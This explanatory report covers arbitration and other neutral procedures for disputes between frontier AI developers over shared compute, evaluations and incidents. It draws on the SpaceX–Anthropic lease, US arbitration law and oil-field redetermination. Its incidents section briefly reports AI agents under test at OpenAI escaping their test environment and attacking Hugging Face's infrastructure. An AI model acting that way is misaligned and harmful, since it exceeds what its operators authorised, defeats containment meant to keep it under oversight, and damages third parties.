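# Arbitration and neutral adjudication between AI developers: disputes over shared compute, evaluations and incidents

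## What might AI developers need a neutral party to decide?

Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties to a dispute choose a person or panel to decide it and agree to be bound by the decision. It is one of several procedures in which someone with no stake in the outcome helps the parties settle or decides for them. Merchants, shipowners and builders have used such procedures for centuries. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, could now need them too, because they rent compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI models) from their rivals, they test one another's models, and one company's AI system can break into another company's computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buys compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its share prospectus describes all three as investors, competitors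 and customers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

In May 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that had absorbed Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, leased its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic. Musk then wrote on the social network X that SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". No court has settled who would decide whether it had. The software developer Simon Willison, who reproduced the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), guessed that Musk himself would decide, and called this a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic. The condition did not appear in the press release, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, found it unclear whether the contract contains it.

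If it does, somebody would have to establish what the AI did, judge whether that amounted to harm to humanity, and read the contract to see whether SpaceX could withdraw the machines at once. Musk is badly placed to do any of this because SpaceX trains a competing model, Grok. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* also reports that later in May he gave a second possible reason for wanting the capacity back, a shortage of compute. Such a shortage would give SpaceX a motive to find harm, and Anthropic has an equally strong motive to find none.

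Companies in this position can agree beforehand on who will decide and how. The harder question, and the central one here, is which parts of such an arrangement would work without a court or government that has power over every party.

### Compute, evaluations and incidents

Disputes over compute are the most ordinary. A supplier may deliver late, deliver less than it promised, or cut the customer off without good reason, and a customer may refuse to pay for capacity it did not use. Turner (2026), in *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution*, expects disputes over minimum-purchase commitments, service levels, export controls and force majeure (events outside a party's control that excuse it from performing). Turner thinks many of the early ones will look like familiar contract claims.

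*SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter that works from company filings, reports that SpaceX's contract with Google required it to deliver about 110,000 chips by 30 September 2026, with Google paying $920 million a month from October. If SpaceX missed the date, Google could, after a month's grace, terminate the contract or take fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee. A dispute over whether SpaceX had delivered would depend on hand-over tests and logs of power and uptime. Other contracts leave more to judgement. Infobae reports that Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable except for a serious breach that goes uncorrected, and reasonable engineers could disagree about what is serious and what counts as corrected. The usual remedy is money, but a developer halfway through a training run will first want an interim measure, which is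 a temporary order that keeps the machines running until the final decision.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Disputes over evaluations become likely once the results have consequences, as they would under several proposals. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess each company's safety controls. The accord sets no detailed testing standards and does not identify the auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow the pace of frontier development. The first step would be embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an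 analysis of the idea by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the allocation of liability among the legal risks that participants would have to manage.

If one developer slows down on condition that a rival does the same, a test result can become a trigger, meaning an event that changes the parties' rights or duties under a contract. Typically, one developer would claim that a rival's model had crossed an agreed threshold, and the rival would answer that the test was faulty. To decide, a neutral party would need the exact version of the model, the prompts, the software wrapped around it, the number of attempts, the raw transcripts and the scoring code, much of which is secret. The complaining party would want a new test under agreed conditions, a correction to a published result, or a delay in releasing the model. The remedy is seldom money, because nobody could say how much a wrong test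 score cost a competitor.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operator authorised. Unlike disputes over compute or evaluations, a dispute over an incident may involve parties that have never dealt with each other. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A company in Hugging Face's position might seek clean-up costs, an account of what the agents reached, and changes to prevent a recurrence. The evidence lies in both companies' logs and in how the operator configured and contained its models. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* points out that only a few engineers on each side may understand this evidence, and that the company best able to explain its own decisions has a strong incentive to describe them favourably.

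JAMS charges for mediators and arbitrators, so its preference for mediation carries somewhat less weight. More usefully, it suggests joint sessions with neutral experts to establish a shared account of what happened, followed by enforceable commitments on testing and on notifying other organisations. A damages award would not provide these. JAMS also concedes that mediation cannot replace a forensic investigation, mandatory reporting to regulators or the rights of people who did not take part.

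Arbitration requires consent, which two companies with no contract between them will not have given unless both joined some wider agreement before the incident. Otherwise, the victim would have to ask the other company to agree to arbitration afterwards, when that company may already suspect that it would lose.

A single dispute can also fall into more than one category. If the contract includes SpaceX's harm condition, a claim under it would be about a lease, the evidence would be about an incident, and an evaluation might be the best way to find out whether the model would do the same thing again.

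### From negotiation to arbitration

Lawyers often arrange the available procedures as a ladder, and many commercial contracts require the parties to try the lower steps first.

| Procedure | Who decides | On what question | How far the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The parties | Whatever they choose to discuss | Only if they sign a settlement, which is then a contract |
| Mediation | The parties, with help from a neutral person who cannot impose a result | The same, including future conduct that the contract does not cover | Only if they sign a settlement |
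| Expert determination | A specialist | A defined technical or valuation question | As a term of the contract, and usually final on that question |
| Dispute board | A standing panel that the parties appoint when the contract begins | Disputes as they arise during the contract | As the contract provides: a recommendation, or a decision that the parties must follow unless a later tribunal changes it |
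| Arbitration | A tribunal, usually of one or three arbitrators | Any dispute that the arbitration clause covers, on law as well as fact | A final award, which courts will enforce and seldom reopen |

Either party can refuse the outcome of negotiation or mediation. In expert determination and more formal procedures, a party can be bound by a decision against it, except before a board that only makes recommendations. An expert's finding is harder to enforce than an award, which is the binding decision of an arbitral tribunal. A company that ignores an expert's finding has broken a contract, but the winner must usually bring a further claim to make the company pay. An award already has a legal status close to that of a court judgment.

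Suppose developer A rents 10,000 chips from its rival B for 36 months at $30 million a month. B promises that 99 per cent of the chips will be "available", and the monthly fee falls in proportion to any shortfall. In the first month, a cooling failure damages a network switch, and 500 chips lose their connection to the rest. B counts them as available because they still have power, and reports 100 per cent. A cannot use them for training, so it reports 95 per cent and claims a fee reduction of four per cent, or $1.2 million.

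During negotiation, engineers from both companies compare logs. They agree on which chips had power but disagree on whether the 500 could still exchange data at a useful speed, and they can't resolve that disagreement.

A mediator talks to each side separately and learns that A cares more about a quick repair than about the money. She suggests that B replace the switch within ten days and pay half. A will accept only if B also agrees on what "available" means for the rest of the contract. B refuses, because if the same fault occurred in all 36 months, it would have to pay $43.2 million.

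In *expert determination*, a network engineer named in the contract to decide technical questions examines the switch records and finds that the 500 chips could not exchange data with the others. This settles the factual question, but the engineer has no mandate to decide whether chips in that condition are "available", because that depends on the meaning of the contract. If the parties draft the expert clause loosely, they can end up in a second dispute over which questions the expert may decide.

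The dispute board is a standing panel that already knows the site and the contract. Within a few weeks it rules that a chip counts as available only if the customer can train on it, and that B must grant the reduction for now.

*Arbitration.* B takes the matter to a tribunal, arguing that the board misread the contract and that the cooling fault is excused because a failure of the public power grid caused it. The arbitrators treat the engineer's finding as settled, hear both sides on the two legal points, and issue an award. The arbitrators' and lawyers' fees might well exceed $1.2 million, so arbitration makes sense for B only because 35 months remain.

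The Colossus question would be poorly suited to this escalation process. An expert could establish what a model did on a given day, but no technical discipline measures harm to humanity. The phrase would therefore reach a tribunal almost undefined, and three arbitrators would have to give it a meaning that the parties had not agreed on.

### What a common legal authority supplies

A common legal authority is a court or government that can enforce its orders against every party to a dispute. American courts fill this role for two developers whose offices and assets are in the United States. An American developer and a Chinese developer may have no authority that both would obey in a matter their governments cared about. A common legal authority can supply three things, and a mechanism may need only one of them.

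If B ignores A's request for arbitration, a court can order B to take part. A well-drafted arbitration clause can reduce the need for such an order by letting an outside institution appoint an arbitrator in B's place and letting the tribunal continue in B's absence. Even so, B must have signed the clause. A court can hear a claim against a company that never agreed to anything, so incidents between companies with no contract depend more on courts than disputes under a lease do.

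It can also compel evidence. In the invented dispute, B holds the switch records, and if B withholds them, the arbitrators can assume that the records would have hurt its case. The arbitrators cannot send anyone to copy B's servers, and the manufacturer of the switch can decline to help because it did not sign the arbitration agreement. Courts have powers over both B and the manufacturer. A and B could reduce the problem beforehand by sending a copy of the logs to a neutral custodian as the machines produce them, which is easy for uptime records and much harder for the internal workings of an unreleased model.

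Last, a court can enforce the result. It can seize money from a bank account, which an arbitrator cannot do. Where the remedy is a fee reduction, A may not need the court, since it can deduct $1.2 million from its next payment if the contract allows. In other cases, physical control gives one side an advantage. A data centre's operator can switch the customer off first and argue afterwards, and only an enforceable interim order or the prospect of losing something more valuable than the machines would deter it. The parties to the Colossus agreements have limited the stakes in a simpler way. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that either side may cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. A company that cancels this way doesn't have to prove anything, so the harm condition would matter mainly if SpaceX wanted its capacity back sooner.

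### Agreements between developers, and what the public record contains

Many people think poorly of arbitration because companies write it into consumer terms and employment contracts, and individuals must accept it or go without the service or job. Critics object that the consent is nominal, that the clauses often bar class actions, and that the proceedings are private. In 2022 the US Congress gave people with claims of sexual assault or harassment the right to refuse such clauses. Two frontier developers negotiating a compute lease both have lawyers and can refuse the deal, so the objection about consent is weak in their case. The objection about privacy remains stronger, because the public has an interest in what an AI system did even when both companies are content to settle.

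The documents available by late 2026 revealed no agreement between frontier developers that names a standing adjudicator. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the most relevant contracts are not public. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a May 2026 letter in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic. According to the same source, SpaceX justified not filing the agreements by citing the 90-day exit. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its own registration statement in October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists among them a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom. The list includes no SpaceX compute contract, and large parts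 of the commercial agreements are blacked out.

The filed agreements with Google and Amazon are the most likely place to find a counterexample. They may well specify which courts or arbitrators would hear a dispute, as commercial contracts usually do. Such a clause sends one contract's disputes to a forum convened when needed, which falls well short of a permanent body that several developers have agreed to use.

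The closest thing to such a body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to set up on the model of FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation of American securities brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA writes and enforces rules for its members and also runs an arbitration service for disputes between them. The comparison alone does not establish whether the new authority would also arbitrate disputes.

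## What makes an arbitration award binding?

The law requires courts to treat an arbitration award much like a judgment. In the United States, this duty comes mainly from the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, now the first chapter of the United States Code's *Title 9—Arbitration* (2020). Abroad, it comes mainly from the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined.

Suppose developer A paid its rival B $80 million in advance for a year's use of chips, and B never provided them. Their contract sends all disputes to three arbitrators in New York. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. The contract also allows a court to enter judgment on the award. The companies are from different American states. B keeps $30 million in New York bank accounts and owns a data centre in Ireland. When A demands its money back, B replies that the contract is void because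 A lied about its finances to get it, and refuses to take part in any arbitration.

### From the clause to the money

Section 2 of the Act makes a written arbitration clause in a commercial contract "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would defeat any contract. Under section 4, A can ask a federal district court to order B to arbitrate. If B denies that they made an arbitration agreement, the court tries that question first, with a jury if B wants one. If B sues A instead, section 3 requires the judge to pause the lawsuit. The Act alone does not give federal courts power over a case, so two Delaware corporations with an ordinary contract dispute would have to use a state court.

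Even if A's alleged fraud makes the lease void, the arbitration clause survives, because the doctrine of *separability* treats the clause as a separate agreement inside the larger one. Without separability, any company could delay an arbitration for months by alleging fraud. The US Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Prima Paint v. Flood & Conklin* (1967), relying on the reference in section 4 to "the making of the agreement for arbitration". A's alleged lie concerned the lease, so the arbitrators decide whether it makes the lease void. If A had tricked B about the clause itself, say by swapping the page that contained it, a judge would decide whether the clause was valid.

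Arbitrators can also rule on their own jurisdiction (their power to hear the dispute), so they need not stop work whenever a party objects. A court may review that ruling later. American courts presume that the parties wanted a judge to decide which disputes the clause covers and arbitrators to decide procedural points such as missed deadlines. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this division when it let the arbitrator decide a complaint that one side had withheld information. Parties can let arbitrators decide both kinds of question if they say so clearly. Developers have good reason to do this, because one event may be both an incident and a breach of a lease.

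New York is the *seat*, the place whose law and courts supervise the arbitration. The arbitrators could hold the hearing by video or in another city without changing the seat. When B fails to name an arbitrator, a court can appoint one under section 5, because the contract names no institution to do it.

If B stays away, A must still prove that it paid and received nothing before the tribunal can find in its favor, and B must still receive notice of each step. Section 7 lets the arbitrators summon outsiders, such as the chips' manufacturer, to attend and bring their documents, but only a court can enforce the summons.

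The tribunal awards A the full $80 million. Section 9 gives A one year to ask a court to confirm the award, and section 12 gives B three months to challenge it. The contract named no court, so A applies to the federal court in Manhattan, where the tribunal made the award. The judge must confirm the award unless B proves one of the grounds in the Act, and under section 13 the judgment has the same force as any other. A then obtains a writ of execution, a court order to seize property, and collects the $30 million in B's New York accounts, but it needs an Irish court to collect the remaining $50 million.

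### Grounds for refusing an award

B can ask the court in New York to set the award aside, which would leave A with nothing to enforce there. B can also ask the court in Ireland to refuse enforcement, which would protect only what B owns in Ireland. Section 10 of the Act lists the grounds for setting an award aside, and Article V of the New York Convention lists the grounds for refusing enforcement abroad. The Centre for International Law publishes the Convention as *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*.

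| B's objection | Ground for setting aside in New York? | Ground for refusal in Ireland? |
|---|---|---|
| The arbitration agreement was invalid | Not listed, but arbitrators exceed their powers if no agreement gave them any | Yes |
| B had no notice or no fair chance to present its case | Yes, if the arbitrators refused to hear material evidence, refused a justified postponement, or otherwise misbehaved in a way that harmed B's rights | Yes |
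| The award decides matters outside the clause | Yes | Yes, though the court may enforce the rest |
| The tribunal or procedure departed from the agreement | Usually argued as an excess of powers | Yes |
| Fraud, corruption or a biased arbitrator | Yes | Not listed, but a court may treat it as a breach of public policy |
| The award is unfinished, not yet binding, or annulled at the seat | Yes, if it is too incomplete to be final | Yes, if it is not yet binding or a court at the seat has annulled or suspended it |
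| The law does not allow arbitration of the subject, or enforcement would offend public policy | Not listed, though courts have sometimes refused on public policy | Yes, and the court may raise it unprompted |
| The tribunal got the law or the facts wrong | No | No |

Arguments about which subjects can go to arbitration are most likely to involve competition claims. In ordinary disputes, the last row of the table matters more. B must still pay even if the tribunal misread the lease and A deserved nothing. Section 11 lets a court correct an obvious slip, such as an award of $800 million where the tribunal meant $80 million, but the court can't reconsider the tribunal's reasoning.

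Courts also read the listed grounds strictly. In *Fortis*, the losing side discovered that the accounting firm acting as arbitrator had discussed separate work with the winner's lawyers during the case. The Delaware Supreme Court let the award stand because the discussions had not led to any work, and an undisclosed relationship must be "powerfully suggestive of bias" to overturn an award.

A company with a lot at stake might want a judge to check the arbitrators' decision for legal errors. During a lawsuit over the cost of cleaning up a polluted site, Hall Street, a landlord, and Mattel, the toymaker, made an arbitration agreement that required the court to set aside any award containing a legal error. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, a judge found an error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then ruled for Hall Street.

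In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that parties who use the Act's quick route to a judgment cannot add by contract to the grounds in sections 10 and 11. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, relied on the words "must grant" in section 9 and on the fact that the listed grounds concern serious misconduct, not ordinary mistakes of law. He also feared that full appeals would turn arbitration into a prelude to litigation. Justice Stevens dissented, arguing that the Court was refusing to enforce a reasonable, fairly negotiated term.

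Souter noted in the ruling that parties might still get broader review under state law, and the highest courts of California and Texas have since let parties agree to court review for legal errors under their states' statutes. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards* notes that the Court also did not decide whether a tribunal's "manifest disregard of the law" is a further ground for overturning an award. Developers can also agree to allow appeals to a second panel of arbitrators. That seems excessive for a single fee dispute, but it may be worth the delay if the first panel's reading of a safety threshold would govern every later model.

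### Taking the award abroad

Article III of the Convention requires the Irish court to enforce A's award without imposing substantially heavier conditions or fees than it does on Irish awards. A must supply the award and the arbitration agreement, as originals or certified copies. B must prove most of the grounds for refusal. Even if B proves one, the court "may" refuse enforcement but doesn't have to. French courts have enforced awards that courts at the seat had annulled. If B's challenge in New York is still pending, the Irish court can wait for the result and, if A asks, order B to provide security in the meantime.

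The Convention also helps at the start of a dispute. If B had sued A in Dublin to avoid the tribunal, Article II would have required the Irish court to refer the parties to arbitration, unless it found the clause void, inoperative or incapable of being performed.

No treaty of similar reach covers court judgments, which is one reason companies from different countries choose arbitration. China also belongs to the Convention, but membership does not guarantee that its courts would enforce an award its government opposed. Enforcement happens through national courts, so A needs a willing court in each country where it wants to seize B's assets.

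### Orders to stop

A may want an urgent order rather than money. Suppose A and B had agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size until an outside evaluator had tested its predecessor, and A learns that B has already started training one. Appointing three arbitrators can take months, so many institutions will, within days, appoint an *emergency arbitrator* who can order interim measures until the full tribunal exists.

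Until recently, B would usually have learned of the request before the emergency arbitrator acted on it. Under rules that the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a leading arbitration institution, brought into force on 1 June 2026, a party can obtain emergency relief without first notifying the other side, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules*. B would therefore have less time to copy files or move work elsewhere before the order arrived. Troutman, a law firm, says the change closes a gap that had worried practitioners since emergency arbitration began.

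An emergency order against B may be hard to enforce. The Convention requires courts to enforce awards but has no provision on interim measures, and a court can refuse to enforce an award that is not yet binding. The Federal Arbitration Act likewise refers to a "final" award. American courts have differed over emergency orders. In 2011, in *Chinmax v. Alere*, a federal court in California treated one as too provisional to review. In 2013, a federal court in New York confirmed an emergency arbitrator's order that Yahoo resume moving its search service in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's technology. Singapore and Hong Kong have removed much of this doubt by passing statutes that let their courts enforce such orders.

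A could also go straight to a judge. New York law allows a court to issue an injunction in support of an arbitration if the eventual award might otherwise be ineffective. B would then face penalties for contempt of court as soon as it disobeyed. The drawback for A is that court filings are usually public.

An order to stop training is harder to enforce than an order to pay, even when a court backs it. A bank can hand over a developer's money without its consent, but a ban on training works only as long as the developer complies. A judge can fine the developer for contempt only after learning of the breach, and a forbidden run may look much like permitted work from outside. The developer might also move the run to another data centre, perhaps in another country.

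Delay makes this worse. If training takes 90 days and B contests the order for 60, two thirds of the run may be over before B faces any fine. A can collect a debt 60 days late, with interest, but a finished training run is much harder to undo, because a court that ordered B to delete the model would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

A's position is stronger if B rents its machines. A federal injunction also binds outsiders who know about it and actively help someone break it, so the owner of the machines would have a reason to switch them off after receiving a copy. But a wrongful order could cost B a great deal, so an arbitrator or judge would probably require A to put up security for that loss.

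### Three or more developers

A pact on the pace of AI development would probably have more than two members. Arbitration is awkward with more than two parties because it depends on consent. Suppose A has a contract with B for chips, and B has a contract with its landlord, C. B delivers no chips because C finished the building late. B can add C to A's arbitration (*joinder*) only if all three have consented, either directly or by accepting institutional rules that allow it. Merging two arbitrations (*consolidation*) also requires consent.

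Without it, B must fight two cases and could lose both, because one tribunal might hold B liable to A for finishing the building late while the other finds that C finished on time and owes B nothing. Matching clauses in all the contracts, or one umbrella agreement that every developer signs, would largely avoid this. However, the ICC's new "highly expedited" procedure, which aims at a final award within three months, does not allow joinder or consolidation, as Mondaq's *The Revised 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules* explains. Parties have to opt into it, and it is better suited to a simple dispute between two companies.

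Agreeing to arbitrate doesn't settle who chooses the arbitrators. In 1981 Dutco, a construction company from Dubai, formed a consortium with two German companies, Siemens and BKMI, to build a cement works in Oman. Their contract provided for three arbitrators under the ICC's rules. Dutco later brought separate claims against both partners in a single arbitration. Dutco chose one arbitrator, and the German companies had to choose one jointly, which they did under protest. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld this arrangement, reasoning that three companies that agreed on three arbitrators must have foreseen that two of them might have to share a choice.

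France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation (1992), overturned that decision. It held that equality in appointing arbitrators is a matter of public policy, which a party can waive only after the dispute has arisen. Developers who choose a French seat therefore cannot validly agree in advance to an unequal method of appointment. *Ensuring Party Equality in the Process of Designating Arbitrators in Multiparty Arbitration* (Ugarte and Bevilacqua, 2010) describes the ruling as widely credited with drawing attention to the problem. Most leading institutions have since given themselves the power to appoint the whole tribunal in some multiparty cases.

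A later case applied the principle to a clause that appeared to treat the parties equally. Four companies each owned a quarter of Unitel, an Angolan mobile operator. Their agreement let each of them name one arbitrator, and those four would choose a fifth. When one shareholder, PT Ventures, brought a claim against the other three, it objected that its opponents would name three of the five arbitrators. The ICC appointed all five, and the tribunal awarded PT Ventures more than $660 million. The French courts upheld the award because all four companies had equally lost the right to choose.

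Wolters Kluwer's *Whose Side Are You On?* criticises this reasoning for assuming that arbitrators favour whoever appointed them, and warns that parties may not always divide into two sides. Debevoise's *When Egalite Trumps Liberte* (2021) took the case as a reminder that such problems are especially likely with a French seat. A six-member pact could face the same problem with any seat if five developers accused the sixth. Letting an institution appoint all the arbitrators avoids the problem, but the members should put that power in the agreement or adopt rules that include it, as the ICC's rules have since 2021. Otherwise the loser could argue abroad, under Article V, that the tribunal was not the one the parties agreed on.

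### What an expert's finding is worth

An engineer could probably decide faster than three arbitrators whether B delivered any working chips. But if the contract has the engineer act "as an expert and not as an arbitrator", A may be unable to turn the finding into a judgment under section 9. In *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC* (2018), the Delaware Court of Chancery described an earlier case in which a seller tried to confirm an accountant's decision as an award and failed because the contract contained this kind of wording. If A also failed, it would be left with a claim for breach of contract and could not count on the New York Convention, which covers arbitral awards.

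*Penton* cites a survey in which 24 American states distinguished experts from arbitrators and 22 no longer did. Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether the Federal Arbitration Act covers expert determination. Delaware courts look mainly at how much authority the parties gave the decision-maker. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Decision Drawing Line Between Expert and Arbitrator* describes an August 2026 decision about an accountant who had only accounting questions to answer. The court treated the accountant as an expert even though the contract called the result an "arbitration award".

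An expert who interprets a contract may also face closer review than an arbitrator. In *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc.* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2023), a company's agreement with a former director let a committee of its board give "final and binding" interpretations of his stock options. The committee ruled for the company without giving reasons, and the lower court dismissed his case. The Supreme Court agreed that the committee's process was not arbitration, partly because the clause gave neither side a right to present its case and gave the committee no power to award a remedy. It therefore held that the lower court should have reviewed the committee's legal conclusions.

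Expert determination lets the parties agree to court review that *Hall Street* would bar under the Act. Stradley's *Expertly Avoiding Arbitration Pitfalls in M&A* describes a Delaware case in which the contract allowed a court to review an accountant's finding for "manifest error". The buyer argued that the Act's limits should apply instead, but the court rejected that argument.

Experts can also investigate for themselves. In a 1910 case that *Penton* discusses, appraisers valuing a waterworks for the city of Omaha had examined the company's books with no city representative present. The US Supreme Court said this would have invalidated an arbitration but accepted it from appraisers. An engineer could examine server logs in the same way. If the contract makes the engineer's findings binding on a later tribunal, as in the dispute over the 500 disconnected chips, A can get the technical question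 settled quickly and still get an award that courts will enforce.

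## How could disputes over shared compute be settled?

A company needs someone to rule on a compute dispute if it must keep paying for years, or if its training run depends on machines that the owner wants back. It seldom needs a ruling if it can leave the contract on short notice. Under their 2026 agreements, SpaceX and Anthropic are locked in for some months and free to leave during the rest.

### The SpaceX–Anthropic agreements

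The deal announced on 6 May 2026 gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The price and length became public only because Anthropic and SpaceX were both preparing to sell shares. Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's first description of the terms, which SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) revised two weeks later. Anthropic described a larger arrangement in an October filing, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes.

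| | SpaceX, 20 May | SpaceX, 3 June | Anthropic, 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Colossus 1 and 2 | About 325,000 Nvidia chips across both sites | All contracted capacity due by December 2026 |
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion, less in May and June | The same | About $3.1 billion after full delivery |
| End of term | May 2029 | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| When either side may first give notice | At any time | After three months | January 2027 under one agreement, March 2027 under another |
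| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic could pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, but IBTimes UK notes that this total is not guaranteed. If either company gives notice as early as it can, the agreements will end around April and May 2027.

Musk's public account of the terms does not match the filings, and a tribunal would go by the signed contracts. On 28 May he wrote on X that the deal was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter", as CNA reported. Taken literally, that means neither side could leave in less than about 270 days. The terms SpaceX filed the following week allow a company to leave after about 180 days (three months plus 90 days' notice), and the May version would have allowed it after 90. At $1.25 billion a month, each 90-day difference is worth about $3.75 billion.

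Musk's harm condition has even less support. In the posts that Willison reproduces, Musk described a policy towards AI customers in general and cited no clause. The condition appears in neither SpaceX's June description of the agreements nor the terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's filing. No known filing confirms it, though the unpublished contracts could still contain it.

SpaceX told investors that it could reallocate the capacity to its own projects if it needed to, which the 90-day exit allows. Musk later wrote that using the compute as leverage against Anthropic was "not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. Anthropic would struggle to enforce that assurance, since commercial contracts usually provide that the written document is the whole agreement.

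### Leaving instead of asking for a ruling

Suppose developer A rents chips from B and believes B is overcharging it by $100 million a month. If A can leave on 90 days' notice and find the same chips elsewhere, it would lose about $300 million during the notice period. If it is locked in for another 30 months, it stands to lose $3 billion. An arbitration often takes more than a year, so if A could leave, it would probably give notice and, at most, claim back what it had already overpaid, whereas if it were locked in, it would need a ruling.

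This reasoning assumes that A can get compute elsewhere. In June SpaceX's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that either company could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", and that SpaceX could easily find other customers because frontier compute was scarce. The same scarcity would make it hard for Anthropic to leave. IBTimes UK puts Anthropic's total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at about $900.9 billion, so the SpaceX ceiling is only about 13 per cent of them. But commitments for chips in 2028 would not help Anthropic if it lost access to SpaceX's machines in April 2027.

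Ending the contract would also hurt SpaceX. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5 per cent of its $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Still, when compute is scarce, an exit right mostly strengthens the supplier. SpaceX could threaten to end the contract unless Anthropic paid more, and an arbitrator could do nothing about it, because giving notice would not breach the contract.

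During the non-cancellable months, neither company can end the contract by giving notice if they disagree over late delivery or unusable chips. That period is short, but it is long enough for an expert or a dispute board to rule, though probably not for a three-member tribunal appointed after the dispute began.

OpenAI had a right to end its supply contract with SpaceX, so it did not have to prove an accusation against the company. In 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and offered OpenAI's models inside it. On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would end the contract, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's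 outputs to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To End Cursor Model Access After SpaceX Acquisition* explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI needed to show only that SpaceX now owned Cursor, which nobody disputed. No tribunal had to decide whether past breaches made future ones likely enough to justify cancellation, which would have been hard.

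The withdrawal was fairly orderly. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed, and let Cursor choose an earlier date. It kept existing models available in the meantime but refused to supply new ones. *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, published by Tom's Guide, describes ways users can keep using OpenAI's models afterwards, such as connecting their own OpenAI accounts to some of Cursor's features. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that OpenAI served only five per cent of Cursor's customers and that the companies were talking. It is unconfirmed whether access ended on 12 November or the talks produced another arrangement.

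Before the takeover, SpaceX and Cursor had themselves agreed on what a separation would cost. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with compute and obtained an option to buy the company. SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees if it gave up the option, or if Cursor ended the option agreement because of a material breach that SpaceX had failed to correct. Giving up the option would have required no adjudication, but a disputed breach might well have required a tribunal to decide whether it was material.

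### Redetermining shares in an oil field

Companies that build something together can't easily leave the project, and oil companies have long had this problem. A reservoir often extends under areas licensed to different companies. If each drilled for itself, they would race to drain it and waste much of the oil, so they usually develop the field as a single unit and divide the costs and output. Each company's share depends on how much oil lies under its own area, which nobody knows accurately at the start. Their contract therefore provides for *redetermination*, a periodic recalculation of the shares.

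The companies begin with shares based on seismic surveys and a few wells. On a date set in the contract, or when one of them asks, they pool the data from newer wells and try to agree on revised shares. If they miss the deadline, an independent petroleum expert takes over. The expert studies the pooled data, hears each company's case, often circulates a draft, and then sets the shares. Some contracts let the expert choose any figure, while others require the expert to pick one of the companies' proposals.

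The companies then adjust how they divided past output and costs. Suppose A and B started with shares of 60 and 40 per cent, and an expert changes these to 55 and 45 after the field has produced 100 million barrels at a cost of $2 billion. A has received 60 million barrels but should have received 55 million, so it gives B five million barrels from its future output. A has also paid $1.2 billion of the costs but should have paid $1.1 billion, so B refunds the difference.

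The expert's power comes from the contract. Governments often require the owners of a shared reservoir to develop it jointly, but the owners usually agree on the method of redetermination themselves, and courts hold the expert to that method. In *Shell UK v Enterprise Oil* (1999), an English court ruled that a redetermination of a North Sea field was not binding because the expert had used different mapping software from what the contract required.

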